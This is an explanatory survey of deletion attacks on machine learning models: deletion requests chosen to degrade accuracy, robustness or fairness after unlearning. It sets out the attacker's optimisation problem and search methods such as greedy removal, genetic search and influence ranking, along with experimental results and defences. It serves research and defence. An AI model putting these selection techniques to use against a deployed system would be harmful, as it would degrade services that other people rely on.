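# Deletion requests chosen to harm a machine learning model's accuracy, robustness or fairness

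## Deletion requests and the attacker who only removes data

A deletion attack is an attempt to harm a machine learning model by asking its operator to remove some of its training data. The attacker doesn't add or alter any data, only requests the deletion of real training examples, chosen because the model works worse without them. Data poisoning, the older way to harm a model through its data, mostly involves adding bad examples before training. Deletion attacks instead use a request process that privacy law may require operators to provide.

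Training data are the examples a model learns from. For an image classifier, each training point is a picture together with a label such as "dog" or "ship". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that turn an input into a prediction, to lower a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of points, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this with new batches many thousands of times.

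The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right, under certain conditions, to have organisations delete their personal data. An organisation can find and erase a record in a database, but a trained model contains no separate record to erase. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that training is incremental. A batch containing someone's record changes the model's parameters, and every later update starts from the changed values, so the record affects all subsequent training. Training is also random. The same data can produce different models and different data can produce the same model, so nobody can tell from the parameters whose data shaped which part. Erasing the stored record doesn't remove its effect on the model, which may still have memorised it.

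A deletion request therefore has to cover both the named training points, called the forget set, and their influence on the trained model. The remaining training points are the retained data. Machine unlearning is any procedure that removes the influence of a forget set from a trained model. It is still mostly a research subject, and Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) judge in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that current methods are not yet suitable for large-scale deployment. For this reason, the attack experiments simulate an operator who grants the requests.

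### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let $D$ be the training set, $S$ the forget set and $A$ the training algorithm. Because training is random, $A(D)$ stands for a whole distribution of possible models. An unlearning procedure $R$ takes the data, the trained model and the forget set, and returns a new model. It achieves exact unlearning if, for every $D$ and $S$,

$$R(D, A(D), S) \;=_d\; A(D \setminus S),$$

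where $=_d$ means "has the same distribution as" and $D \setminus S$ is the retained data. Training on the points and then unlearning them must give the same spread of models as never having used them.

Approximate unlearning is a cheaper edit of the trained parameters that aims to come close to this. Zhao, Qian and colleagues, in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, give a formal version with two tolerances, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $E$ of possible models,

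$$P\big(R(D, A(D), S) \in E\big) \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\, P\big(A(D \setminus S) \in E\big) + \delta .$$

With both tolerances at zero, this becomes exact unlearning. Many practical methods have no such guarantee for deep networks, so researchers check them by experiment. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) notes that the field has no agreed test for whether a method comes close enough to exact unlearning.

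Differential privacy is a training technique that caps how much any one point can contribute to a model, but it does not solve the problem. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that any cap above zero leaves some of the point's influence in the model, and a cap of zero would stop the model from learning.

### How operators carry out unlearning

The simplest method is full retraining, which means discarding the model and training a new one from random parameters on the retained data. This is exact by construction but slow. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites 34 days on 1,024 graphics processors for one training run of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

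Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which is also exact but retrains less. The operator splits the training set into shards and trains one model on each in isolation. Within a shard, the operator adds the data in slices and saves the parameters before each new slice. To classify an input, the operator combines the models' predictions by vote. To delete a point, the operator restores the parameters saved just before the point's slice was added and retrains that shard's model from there. The other models were not trained on the point, so they don't need retraining. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the best-case saving on one request is a factor of 510. On two simple tasks and a handful of requests, Bourtoule and colleagues measured savings of 4.63 and 2.45 times. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data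 and may be weaker as a result.

The approximate procedures leave the trained model in place and edit its parameters. Write $\theta^*$ for the trained parameters and $\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$ for the gradient of the loss on point $z$. Qian, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, describe a first-order and a second-order update, both in a general form that can also replace a point with a corrected version. When the points simply go, the first-order update is

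$$\theta_u = \theta^* + \tau \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(z;\theta^*).$$

Training moved the parameters downhill on the loss of these points, and this moves them back uphill in one step, whose length the operator sets through $\tau$. The second-order update puts a matrix in place of the single number:

$$\theta_u = \theta^* + H^{-1} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(z;\theta^*).$$

Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed training loss, which describes the loss's curvature. At a minimum, the gradients of all training points add up to zero, so without the points in $S$, the remaining gradients add up to minus the sum over $S$. A Newton step, which moves to where the minimum would be if the loss were exactly quadratic, multiplies the remaining sum by $-H^{-1}$, and the two minus signs cancel. For a single point, $H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$ estimates its influence,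 meaning how far the parameters would shift without it. Deep networks have too many parameters to compute $H$ in full, so operators approximate the product.

Unrolling SGD also adds gradients back, but it computes the forget set's gradients at the initial parameters rather than the final ones. It derives this correction by writing out the sequence of SGD steps and simplifying it with a Taylor expansion. In amnesiac unlearning, the operator logs the parameter change from each training batch that contains points someone might later withdraw, then subtracts the logged changes on request. This also removes the contribution of the other points in those batches, while later updates that built on the subtracted ones remain.

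Fisher unlearning, as Jasiorski and colleagues set it out, uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in each parameter. The update has two parts, a Newton-like step on the retained data and a dose of random noise:

$$\theta_u = \theta^* - F^{-1}\nabla L(\theta^*; D \setminus S) + \sigma F^{-1/4} b,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the retained data, $b$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The noise is largest where the predictions are least sensitive, so that it blurs leftover traces at the smallest cost. For deep networks the method reduces to the noise alone.

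Cianfarani and Cohen's experiments also include two other methods. Relabelling continues training with random labels on the forget set. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate the original everywhere except on the forget set.

### The attacker's problem

Zhao and colleagues treat the choice of points as an optimisation problem. With a limit on the number of requests, it is

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D_t,\; |S| \le k} L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta_u(S)\big), \qquad \theta_u(S) = R(D, A(D), S).$$

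$D_t$ is the part of the training set that the attacker can get removed. The forget set $S$ contains the points the attacker names, $|S|$ is the number of those points, and the request budget $k$ is the largest number the attacker may name. $\theta_u(S)$ is the model after the operator has removed $S$. The attacker's loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$, is lower when the attack on that model is more successful, and $\arg\min$ gives the forget set with the lowest loss.

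The problem is hard because it is nested. To score a single candidate for $S$, the attacker has to work out which model the operator's training or unlearning would produce. Trying every candidate is impractical, since there are roughly $3 \times 10^{40}$ ways to pick ten points from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes.

Only the attacker's loss changes from one aim to another.

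| Aim | Quantity the attacker minimises |
|---|---|
| Make one chosen input come out as label $t$ | The highest score of any other label minus the score of $t$, on that input (below zero, the attack has worked) |
| Make a class or subpopulation fail | Accuracy on test inputs from that class or group |
| Lower overall accuracy | Accuracy on the whole test set |
| Weaken adversarial robustness | Accuracy on test inputs after slight changes designed to fool the model |
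| Widen a fairness gap | Minus the equalized odds gap |

A subpopulation is a group of similar inputs, which may share attributes or lie close together in the model's internal representation. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep predicting correctly when someone slightly alters the input to fool it. Zhao, Qian and colleagues treat the loss of this robustness as the danger in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*. The equalized odds gap is the average of two differences between two groups of people, one in their true-positive rates and the other in their false-positive rates.

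*Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who wants to change one prediction while keeping overall accuracy within a small margin $\alpha$ of its original value. An operator who monitors only overall accuracy would not notice the attack. The formula can include this accuracy limit as another constraint on $S$, but it leaves out other people's requests. Jasiorski and colleagues observe that in a large system ordinary users would be withdrawing data at the same time, which might strengthen the attack or spoil it.

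### What the attacker knows and can request

Jasiorski and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the system. A system-agnostic attacker has none, an output-aware attacker can submit inputs and see the classifications, and a parameter-aware attacker can read the parameters before and after unlearning. Separately from this access, an attacker may know the training set, may even have contributed to it, or may know nothing about it.

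Most papers call an attacker white-box if they know the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box if they do not. The exact definitions vary, so black-box success rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues' black-box attacker knows nothing about the target model beforehand. The attacker trains a substitute model and picks points whose deletion damages it, hoping the target will be damaged too. Barash and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the victim's exact configuration and can train a copy of it. Their black-box attacker may still know the general type of model, and in both settings the attacker can see the entire training set.

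The limits on requests vary just as much. Barash and colleagues cap the budget at the square root of the number of training points, for example 100 points out of 10,000. In one set of tests, Zhao and colleagues remove 1% to 5% of CIFAR-10. Cianfarani and Cohen remove up to 9,000 of 25,000 images, or 36%. The size of $D_t$ matters separately from the budget, because someone who can choose any ten points out of 50,000 has far more choice than someone who can withdraw only their own ten.

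Cianfarani and Cohen calculate how much knowing the training data helps a requester do harm, using an example simple enough to solve by hand. The population has two groups of equal size, each with a single label. The learner memorises the label of any group it has seen and guesses at random on a group it has not. Deletions therefore have no effect until they remove the last point from a group, which raises the error on the whole population from 0 to 1/4. The training set has about $N$ points, split between the groups by chance, and requesters can delete at most $N/2$ of them. A requester who can see the whole training set targets the smaller group and can erase it with probability 3/4, so the expected rise in error is 3/16. Requesters who know only their own record and the general population have to guess which group is smaller. They succeed half the time, so the expected rise is 1/8.

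Cianfarani and Cohen call requesters collective if they can see the full training set, as when members of an authors' guild agree to withdraw their novels together, and individual if they can't. They also ask whether requesters benefit from being adaptive, meaning they see each updated model before choosing the next deletion. If the operator retrains from scratch, a collective requester gains nothing from being adaptive, because the best forget set depends only on the data and the requester can work it out at the start. For individual requesters, Cianfarani and Cohen found a case where being adaptive gave a gain of about 6%. These results are for an idealised learner with perfectly clean labels, and a neural network could behave quite differently.

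### Genuine, altered, never-trained and planted points

In a pure deletion attack, the attacker chooses requests to cause harm, and each request names an unaltered training point, such as a photograph of a ship. The point belongs to $D$, and retraining without it gives a well-defined model to compare against. The attack of Barash and colleagues qualifies, although their attacker drops the points before training and files no request. Under exact unlearning, dropping points before training and deleting them afterwards lead to the same distribution of models, so their results bear directly on deletion. Zhao and colleagues' static attack, which submits all its requests at once, qualifies when it removes whole points. Their sequential attack does not qualify, because the attacker tampers with requests as they arrive and may, for instance, turn a deletion into a small modification.

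Three related kinds of attack fall outside the definition. In the first, the attacker plants points in order to request their deletion later. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes poison that enters training alongside data that mask it, until a request removes the mask. DDPA, from *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), also belongs here, because its requests name points exactly as they entered training but the attacker manufactured those points. In the second, the attacker submits altered copies of real points. Hu and colleagues blend in material from another task or push the copy towards the model's decision boundary, and Qian and colleagues ask the operator to "correct" points by small, bounded amounts. In the third, described in *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu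 and colleagues, 2024), the attacker requests the removal of images that were never in the training set. Forget sets of 10 to 100 such images reduced test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to as low as 3.6%, worse than guessing. Full retraining would be immune to such a request because there is nothing to remove, so all of that damage comes from the unlearning procedure.

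## Harm from missing data and harm from the removal algorithm

A model can get worse after a deletion request for two reasons. It may now lack examples that it needed, or the operator's unlearning procedure may have damaged it while removing them. Telling these apart takes a third model besides the original and the one the operator delivers: a model retrained from scratch on the retained data. Write $a(\theta)$ for test accuracy, $\theta^*$ for the original model, $\theta_r$ for the retrained one and $\theta_u$ for the delivered one. The total loss of accuracy is then

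$$a(\theta^*) - a(\theta_u) \;=\; \underbrace{a(\theta^*) - a(\theta_r)}_{\text{missing-data harm}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(\theta_r) - a(\theta_u)}_{\text{algorithm harm}} .$$

The equation always holds because the retrained model's accuracy cancels out, so $a$ could also be accuracy on one class or on altered inputs. Because training is random, each term should be an average over several runs. Under exact unlearning, the algorithm harm is zero on average, so any remaining harm comes from the missing data.

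*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict the properties of crystals. It measures how far predictions move from the original model to the retrained one, and separately how far the updated model's predictions are from the retrained model's. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) counts only the gap between the retrained and updated models as loss. By that definition, a procedure that matches retraining perfectly causes no loss, even if the deletion request has made the retrained model much worse.

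### Random deletion

Jasiorski and colleagues compared full retraining, SISA with three shards of five slices each, Fisher unlearning, and influence unlearning (the second-order update) on three image datasets. They trained a small network on MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and two larger pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and on AFHQ, a set of 16,130 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals.

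The first experiment removed random samples of 5% to 30% of the training data. Full retraining lost almost no accuracy, even at 30%. SISA's accuracy declined steadily because each of its models had less and less data to learn from. SISA is an exact removal method, so this decline is harm from missing data, to which SISA is more sensitive than full retraining.

Accuracy collapsed under Fisher unlearning even at the smallest deletion, 5% of the data. It was 10.1% on MNIST, 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on AFHQ, about what a model scores if it gives every image the same label. Jasiorski and colleagues changed the batch sizes, the noise strength and other settings, but none of this prevented the collapse.

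Influence unlearning performed better on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 97.8% with 5% of the data removed to 94.1% with 30% removed. On CIFAR-10, the settings mattered more than the amount of data removed. With 5% removed, lowering one cap on the norm from 3 to 1 raised accuracy from 27.4% to 88.3%, but lowering it to 0.5 reduced accuracy to 76.6%. The best result with 10% removed was 94.0%, higher than any result with 5% removed.

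If a procedure ruins a model after a random deletion, then a ruined model after a chosen deletion is not evidence that the points were chosen well. To show that selection matters, an experiment has to run the same procedure, with the same settings, on a random forget set of the same size and find much less harm.

### Requests for 25 images

Jasiorski and colleagues then tried much smaller requests. They trained the model on 70% of each training set and kept the other 30% in reserve. In three cases they asked to delete 25 images from a single class. In the fourth they asked to delete the MNIST images with the "worst 25 logits". Logits are the raw scores a classifier gives each label before converting them to probabilities, so these are apparently the images the model handled worst. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For the two approximate methods, it shows the run closest to the average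 of five runs.

| Request | Original | Retrained | Fisher | Influence | Missing-data harm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25 images of the digit 7 | 99.02 | 98.87 | 84.36 | 90.16 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 25 deer | 91.51 | 90.97 | 66.76 | 80.33 | 0.54 |
| AFHQ, 25 wild animals | 99.33 | 99.40 | 96.87 | 91.67 | −0.07 |
| MNIST, 25 worst logits | 99.02 | 98.72 | 78.19 | 11.71 | 0.30 |

In the worst-logits case, the model lost 87.31 points under the influence update. Missing data accounted for 0.30 of these and the algorithm for the other 87.01. Under the Fisher update, missing data accounted for 0.30 points and the algorithm for 20.53. Even the 0.30 may be chance, since the retrained model did slightly better than the original on AFHQ, and Jasiorski and colleagues report no spread for the retrained models in these tests.

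The two MNIST requests used the same network, number of images and unlearning settings, and differed only in which images were to be deleted, which makes them useful to compare. The comparison is limited because it covers only one forget set of each kind and one budget, with no random set of 25 images as a reference.

Still, the choice of images clearly affected the influence update, which left 90.16% accuracy in one case and 11.71% in the other. This is probably because the update sums the deleted points' gradients. Gradients are close to zero for points the model fits well and large for points it fits badly, so 25 badly fitted points move the parameters much further. Fisher unlearning in deep networks only adds noise, which doesn't depend on those gradients. Its average accuracy over five runs was 84.3% for the sevens and 82.4% for the worst logits, a difference well within the variation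 between runs.

That variation could be very large. On the CIFAR-10 request, five runs of Fisher unlearning averaged 61.7% with a standard deviation of 27.9 points, although the 25 images were the same each time. For the influence update on the worst logits, the paper gives an average of 10.9% and a standard deviation of 21.1 points. That standard deviation must be a mistake, because five runs with that average, one of them at 11.71%, can't have a standard deviation above about 18.5 points. If the decimal point slipped, the correct figure would be 2.1 points, and all five runs would be close to random guessing.

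Jasiorski and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can read the model's parameters is much stronger than a blind one, who doesn't know the training set. Their experiments support this only for approximate unlearning. Choosing the images with the worst logits requires access to the training images and the model's outputs, and under full retraining this access gained the attacker 0.15 points over requesting the deletion of 25 sevens. But this rule picks images that the model handles badly, which are not necessarily the ones whose deletion would harm it most. Jasiorski and colleagues say it is hard to assess how exact unlearning would hold up against stronger attackers.

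### Why the updates break neural networks

Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, explain how a second-order update can go so wrong. Along each eigenvector $v_i$ of the Hessian, the update divides the gradient $g$ by the curvature $\lambda_i$ in that direction. In a trained neural network, many directions are completely flat, so the Hessian has no inverse, and many others are nearly flat. A common fix is the pseudoinverse, which skips the completely flat directions and gives a step of length

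$$\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i:\,\lambda_i \neq 0} \left(\frac{v_i^{\top} g}{\lambda_i}\right)^2}.$$

The nearly flat directions remain in this sum. A gradient component of 0.001 along a direction with curvature 0.000001 produces a step of 1,000. Damping, the other common fix, adds a small constant to every curvature, but the step is still very large if the constant is too small.

Bui and colleagues removed a random 80% of FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, from a small network. Accuracy was 87.84% before the deletion and 84.88% after retraining, but 9.48% after the pseudoinverse update and 8.88% after the damped update. These updates had average lengths of about 3,709 and 839. When they added a penalty on the cube of the step's length, the average length fell to 0.36 and accuracy was 85.19%, slightly above retraining. The removal algorithm's harm, about 75 points relative to retraining,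 therefore came from steps that were far too long.

The same experiment also shows that algorithm harm can be negative. Training the original model further on the retained data gave 88.34%, 3.46 points more than retraining. This doesn't count as successful removal, because the model also classified the deleted images better than the retrained one did (89.35% against 85.43%), a sign that it had forgotten very little.

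Regularised convex models, whose loss has a single minimum and no flat directions, don't have this problem. Shang and colleagues prove that with one to three Newton steps per deletion, the extra loss over retraining shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, even when the requests add up to a fixed share of the data. Deep networks don't always collapse either. *OFMU* (2025), which proposes a new unlearning method, reports that Fisher and influence unlearning kept accuracy reasonably well on CIFAR-10 when the forget set was a whole class. The figures from Jasiorski and colleagues therefore apply to particular implementations and settings, and another operator could see much less damage.

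### Current methods on hard or chosen forget sets

Several more recent methods still lose accuracy when the deleted and retained data are alike. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) tests the removal of the "aquarium fish" class from CIFAR-100. Four recent methods (SalUn, SSD, GDR and DELETE) erased the class but noticeably lowered accuracy on the retained data, especially on the four other classes in the fish group. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) shows theoretically that if the deleted and retained data overlap strongly, updates that forget one damage performance on the other. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) gives a threshold of similarity above which any small update that improves forgetting must lower accuracy on the retained data. An operator can check a request against this threshold before acting on it, and an attacker with the same access could presumably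 look for requests that exceed it.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 14 training points in four clusters: five negative, four positive, one negative and four positive. The best classifier of the kind used gets 13 right and misses the lone negative point. If someone requests the deletion of two points from the last cluster, retraining keeps the same boundary and gets 11 of the remaining 12 right. The common alternative, gradient descent-ascent, lowers the loss on the retained points while raising it on the deleted points. The two deleted points are in the same positions as the two retained points in their cluster, so their gradients cancel and the cluster no longer affects the result. The new boundary gets the lone negative point right but both retained points in the last cluster wrong, so it gets only 10 of the 12 right. Further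 training on the retained data may not repair this, because the model can be stuck in a local minimum.

On CIFAR-10, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that most runs of gradient ascent, with or without descent steps, either changed almost nothing or broke the model. When the forget set contained highly influential points, no run showed any sign of unlearning.

Few experiments vary both the choice of data points and the unlearning method. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) varies both, removing either a random 10% of the data or the 10% whose gradients aligned most with the average training gradient. On CIFAR-10, retraining gave 76.41% accuracy after random deletion and 74.25% after ranked deletion. Seven unlearning methods all scored between 61% and 64% under both kinds of deletion. At face value, ranked deletion lowered the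 retrained model's accuracy by about two percentage points, while using an unlearning method instead of retraining reduced accuracy by eleven or more. These numbers need caution, because the drop from random to ranked deletion after retraining was between 2.1 and 2.2 percentage points on all four datasets, which is strangely uniform for tasks as different as MNIST and CIFAR-100. The paper also gives 67.91% elsewhere for what appears to be the same retrained CIFAR-10 model.

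A forget set can be hard to unlearn even if the model would be just as accurate without it. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) searched CIFAR-10 for the points hardest to unlearn. Models retrained without them were as accurate as models retrained without randomly chosen points, and sometimes more accurate. The retrained models also still classified nearly all the deleted images correctly, which suggests that the retained data contained close substitutes. Polat and colleagues measured this effect in synthetic data made up of groups of similar records. After they deleted a record with no others in its group and retrained, the median squared error on that record was 0.326 times the model's ordinary test error. When one similar record remained in the training set, it was 0.041 times. To cause harm through missing data, an attacker therefore has to find points that the retained data can't replace.

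### Healing and the objection to it

Jasiorski and colleagues propose a repair called healing. The operator keeps some spare examples out of training. After unlearning a point, the operator finds the most similar spare example and, if it is similar enough, trains the model a little further with that example included. In a stricter version, the operator finds a "twin" in advance for every point that needs protection. The experiments measured similarity on raw pixels or on the network's internal features.

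After the 25-image requests for a single class, healing restored accuracy to about the level of full retraining. On CIFAR-10, the best results were 91.41% after Fisher unlearning and 91.21% after influence unlearning, compared with 90.97% for the retrained model. Most of the recovery seems to come from the extra training. Training on the retained data alone, with no twins, gave the best result in two of the six longer tests and did nearly as well in others. In the worst-logits case, the influence model's accuracy rose from 11.71% to 87.73% with the best set of twins, but to 92.65% with randomly chosen replacements.

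Keeping a reserve itself lowers accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model scored 95.27% when trained on the full dataset and 91.51% when trained on 70% of it. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is seven times the missing-data harm from deleting the 25 deer.

The main objection to healing is that it may bring back what the operator was supposed to remove. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge this "paradox" and say that healing suits cases where unlearning only has to meet a formal requirement. Further training can revive forgotten data even without twins. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues unlearned unusual pictures of aeroplanes from a CIFAR-10 model, lowering its accuracy on them to about 50%. Training the model further on only the retained data raised that accuracy to nearly 100%. A model retrained from scratch stayed at 50%,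 so the unlearning methods had hidden the pictures' influence without removing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that training an unlearned model on separate, harmless data tends to bring forgotten content back.

The objection is weaker against the twins themselves. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that formal unlearning only has to remove what a model knows because it trained on the forget set. If the model learns the same thing from someone else's photograph, the operator has still met that requirement. An operator could retrain from scratch on the retained data plus the twins, and nothing from the deleted points would remain. The risk comes from applying healing after an approximate method has only partly removed the deleted points' influence.

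Operators can avoid harm from the removal algorithm by switching to a better one, or to full retraining if they have the resources, but harm from missing data remains even when they carry out the request perfectly. The test for any deletion attack is therefore whether the harm persists under exact unlearning. Running this test means retraining the model several times without the chosen points and several times without the same number of random points, then comparing the results.

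## How the points to delete are chosen

Retraining the model without each possible forget set in turn would reveal the most harmful one, but this would take too long even for small problems. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) gives the example of choosing 4 points out of 400, which can be done in just over a billion ways. At one second per run, trying them all would take more than 33 years. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) puts the time for 16 points out of 16,500 at over $10^{46}$ years.

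Choosing the most harmful points to delete is mathematically the same problem as checking whether a statistical study's conclusion depends on a handful of its data points. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) study the second problem in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. They note that a close variant is NP-hard even in linear regression, so nobody expects a fast method that always finds the best set. They also doubt that a fast method can guarantee a nearly best set. Repeatedly picking the best single point achieves at least about 63% of the best possible effect if each point adds no more than it would have added earlier. Deletions often don't meet this condition, because deleting the last few points of a group can matter more than deleting the first few.

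### Neighbours, greedy removal and genetic search

Barash and colleagues use three search methods to change a single prediction. Suppose the model correctly labels a photograph "cat" and the attacker wants the model to label it "dog".

The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from the photograph to every training point not labelled "dog", then deletes the $k$ closest. For simple classifiers, the attacker doesn't need a model. For deep networks on CIFAR-10, Barash and colleagues ran the images through a different network, GoogLeNet, and compared its internal representations instead of the pixels.

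The idea is that a good learner has to fit the labels around the photograph, where only dogs are left after the deletions. Barash and colleagues prove that if dogs near the photograph make up a larger share of all data than the learner's error rate, the learner must label part of that neighbourhood "dog". However, the proof requires deleting every nearby point with a different label, which may take more deletions than the budget allows. It also doesn't guarantee that the photograph itself lies in the part that changes.

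In greedy removal, the attacker leaves out each training point in turn, trains a model without it and records the probability that the model assigns to "cat" for the photograph. The attacker then moves the point whose absence gives the lowest probability into the forget set and repeats the procedure on the remaining data until the forget set reaches its size limit. In one of Barash and colleagues' set-ups, with 400 handwritten digits and 20 deletions, this takes 7,810 training runs.

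Genetic search tests whole forget sets. It works as follows:

1. Draw two random sets of $k$ points as "parents".
2. Make a number of "offspring", each with $k$ points drawn at random from the two parents combined.
3. Replace each point in an offspring, with probability $1/k$, by a random training point. This changes about one point per set and keeps the search from getting stuck.
4. Train a model without each set and record the probability of "dog".
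5. Keep the two best sets as the next parents and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of generations, the attacker uses the best set found. (The published scoring formula trains the model on the offspring itself, which must be a slip, since the attack depends on the data that remain.)

Greedy and genetic search both require training a model. A black-box attacker has to train a substitute for the target, such as a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel in place of a linear one. Barash and colleagues found that genetic search usually worked best in white-box attacks and nearest-neighbour deletion in black-box attacks. A plausible reason is that genetic search tailors the forget set to one model, while the distances used in nearest-neighbour deletion depend much less on the model.

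### Ranking by influence

Influence functions estimate the effect of each deletion without retraining. Give every training point $z_i$ a weight $w_i$ and let the trained parameters depend on the weights:

$$\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, \ell(z_i;\theta).$$

With all weights at 1, this is ordinary training, and setting $w_i$ to 0 deletes point $i$. The influence function measures how the parameters respond to a tiny change in $w_i$, then assumes that they keep responding at the same rate all the way down to 0. The resulting estimate of how much the attacker's loss changes is

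$$s_i = \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^*).$$

The product $H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^*)$ is the predicted shift in the parameters, where $H$ is again the Hessian of the summed training loss. Multiplying this shift by the transpose (marked $\top$) of the gradient of the attacker's loss, $\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)$, gives the number $s_i$. If $s_i$ is negative, deleting the point should help the attacker.

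The standard estimate for a group of points is the sum of their scores, so the attacker can sort the scores and take the $k$ most negative, which is the method of Broderick and colleagues. This takes little compute because the attacker computes $H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)$ only once and multiplies it by each point's gradient.

This only works if the attacker's loss is smooth. Accuracy changes in jumps, so an attacker would use the average test loss instead. An attack on fairness likewise needs a smooth substitute for the equalized odds gap. Hu and colleagues point out that the training loss fails as a target even though it is smooth, because training has already brought its gradient to zero, which makes every score zero.

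After ranking the points, the attacker can retrain once without the chosen set to measure the real effect of deleting it. The worst possible set must be at least as harmful. Broderick and colleagues used this check on published economics studies. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, removing one observation out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Other results survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. The fragile results were weak relative to the noise in the data. Results can be fragile without gross outliers or a wrong statistical model, and a larger dataset doesn't necessarily fix this.

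### Relaxing the keep-or-delete choice

Zhao and colleagues search for the whole forget set at once by gradient descent. The attacker can get $P$ points removed, and each point $z_p$ has an indicator $\omega_p$, equal to 1 for "delete" and 0 for "keep". Gradient descent can't work with a choice between two values, so they let $\omega_p$ take any value from 0 to 1 and put it through a steep S-shaped curve. For whole deletions under the second-order unlearning method, the relaxed update is

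$$\theta_u(\omega) = \theta^* + H^{-1} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\varphi(2\omega_p-1)}}\, \nabla \ell(z_p;\theta^*).$$

$\theta_u(\omega)$ stands for the parameters after unlearning, $\omega$ for the list of all indicators, and $\varphi$ for the steepness of the curve. The fraction is the degree to which the update deletes point $p$. With $\varphi = 10$, for example, it is 0.5 at $\omega_p = 0.5$, 0.88 at 0.6 and above 0.999 at 0.9. Zhao and colleagues' full formula also covers requests that replace a point with an altered copy. For these requests, it subtracts the copy's gradient from the original's.

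The attacker computes $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_u(\omega))$, works out how it changes with each $\omega_p$ and adjusts all the indicators together, then puts the points with $\omega_p \ge 0.5$ in the forget set. This threshold doesn't limit the size of the set, so an attacker who can request only a fixed number of deletions would have to keep only the highest values or add a penalty for each deletion. A steep curve keeps the indicators close to 0 or 1, so rounding them changes little, but it is almost flat away from the middle, so an indicator that moves there early may hardly move again.

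The gradient for each indicator is closely related to the influence score. By the chain rule, it is the slope of the S-curve times

$$\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_u)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_p;\theta^*).$$

The only difference from $s_p$ is that the attacker's gradient is computed at the current $\theta_u$ instead of $\theta^*$. The method can therefore account for how earlier choices have already moved the model, for instance past the point where the target's label changes. It still adds up the parameter shifts and keeps $H$ fixed, which is exact if the operator uses the second-order update but approximate if the operator retrains.

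The table compares the costs for 20 deletions from 400 points. "One run" means training the original model, which a white-box attacker already has.

| Method | Training runs | Other main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | None for simple models | 400 distances |
| Greedy removal | 7,810 | None |
| Genetic search | One per candidate set in each generation | None |
| Influence ranking | One | One calculation with $H^{-1}$, then 400 products |
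| Relaxation | One | Calculations with $H^{-1}$ at every gradient step |

### Why influence underestimates unusual points

A small regression shows where the influence approximation goes wrong. Fit a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, to the point $(1, 1)$, which occurs three times, and the point $(4, -4)$, which occurs once. The least-squares slope is

$$\theta^* = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{3 - 16}{3 + 16} = -\frac{13}{19} \approx -0.68.$$

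Without the last point, the line passes exactly through the other three and has slope 1. The influence estimate uses the loss $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$. Its gradient on the last point is $x(\theta^* x - y) = 96/19$, and the summed curvature is $H = \sum x^2 = 19$. The predicted shift is $96/19^2 \approx 0.27$, so the predicted slope is about $-0.42$, which has the wrong sign.

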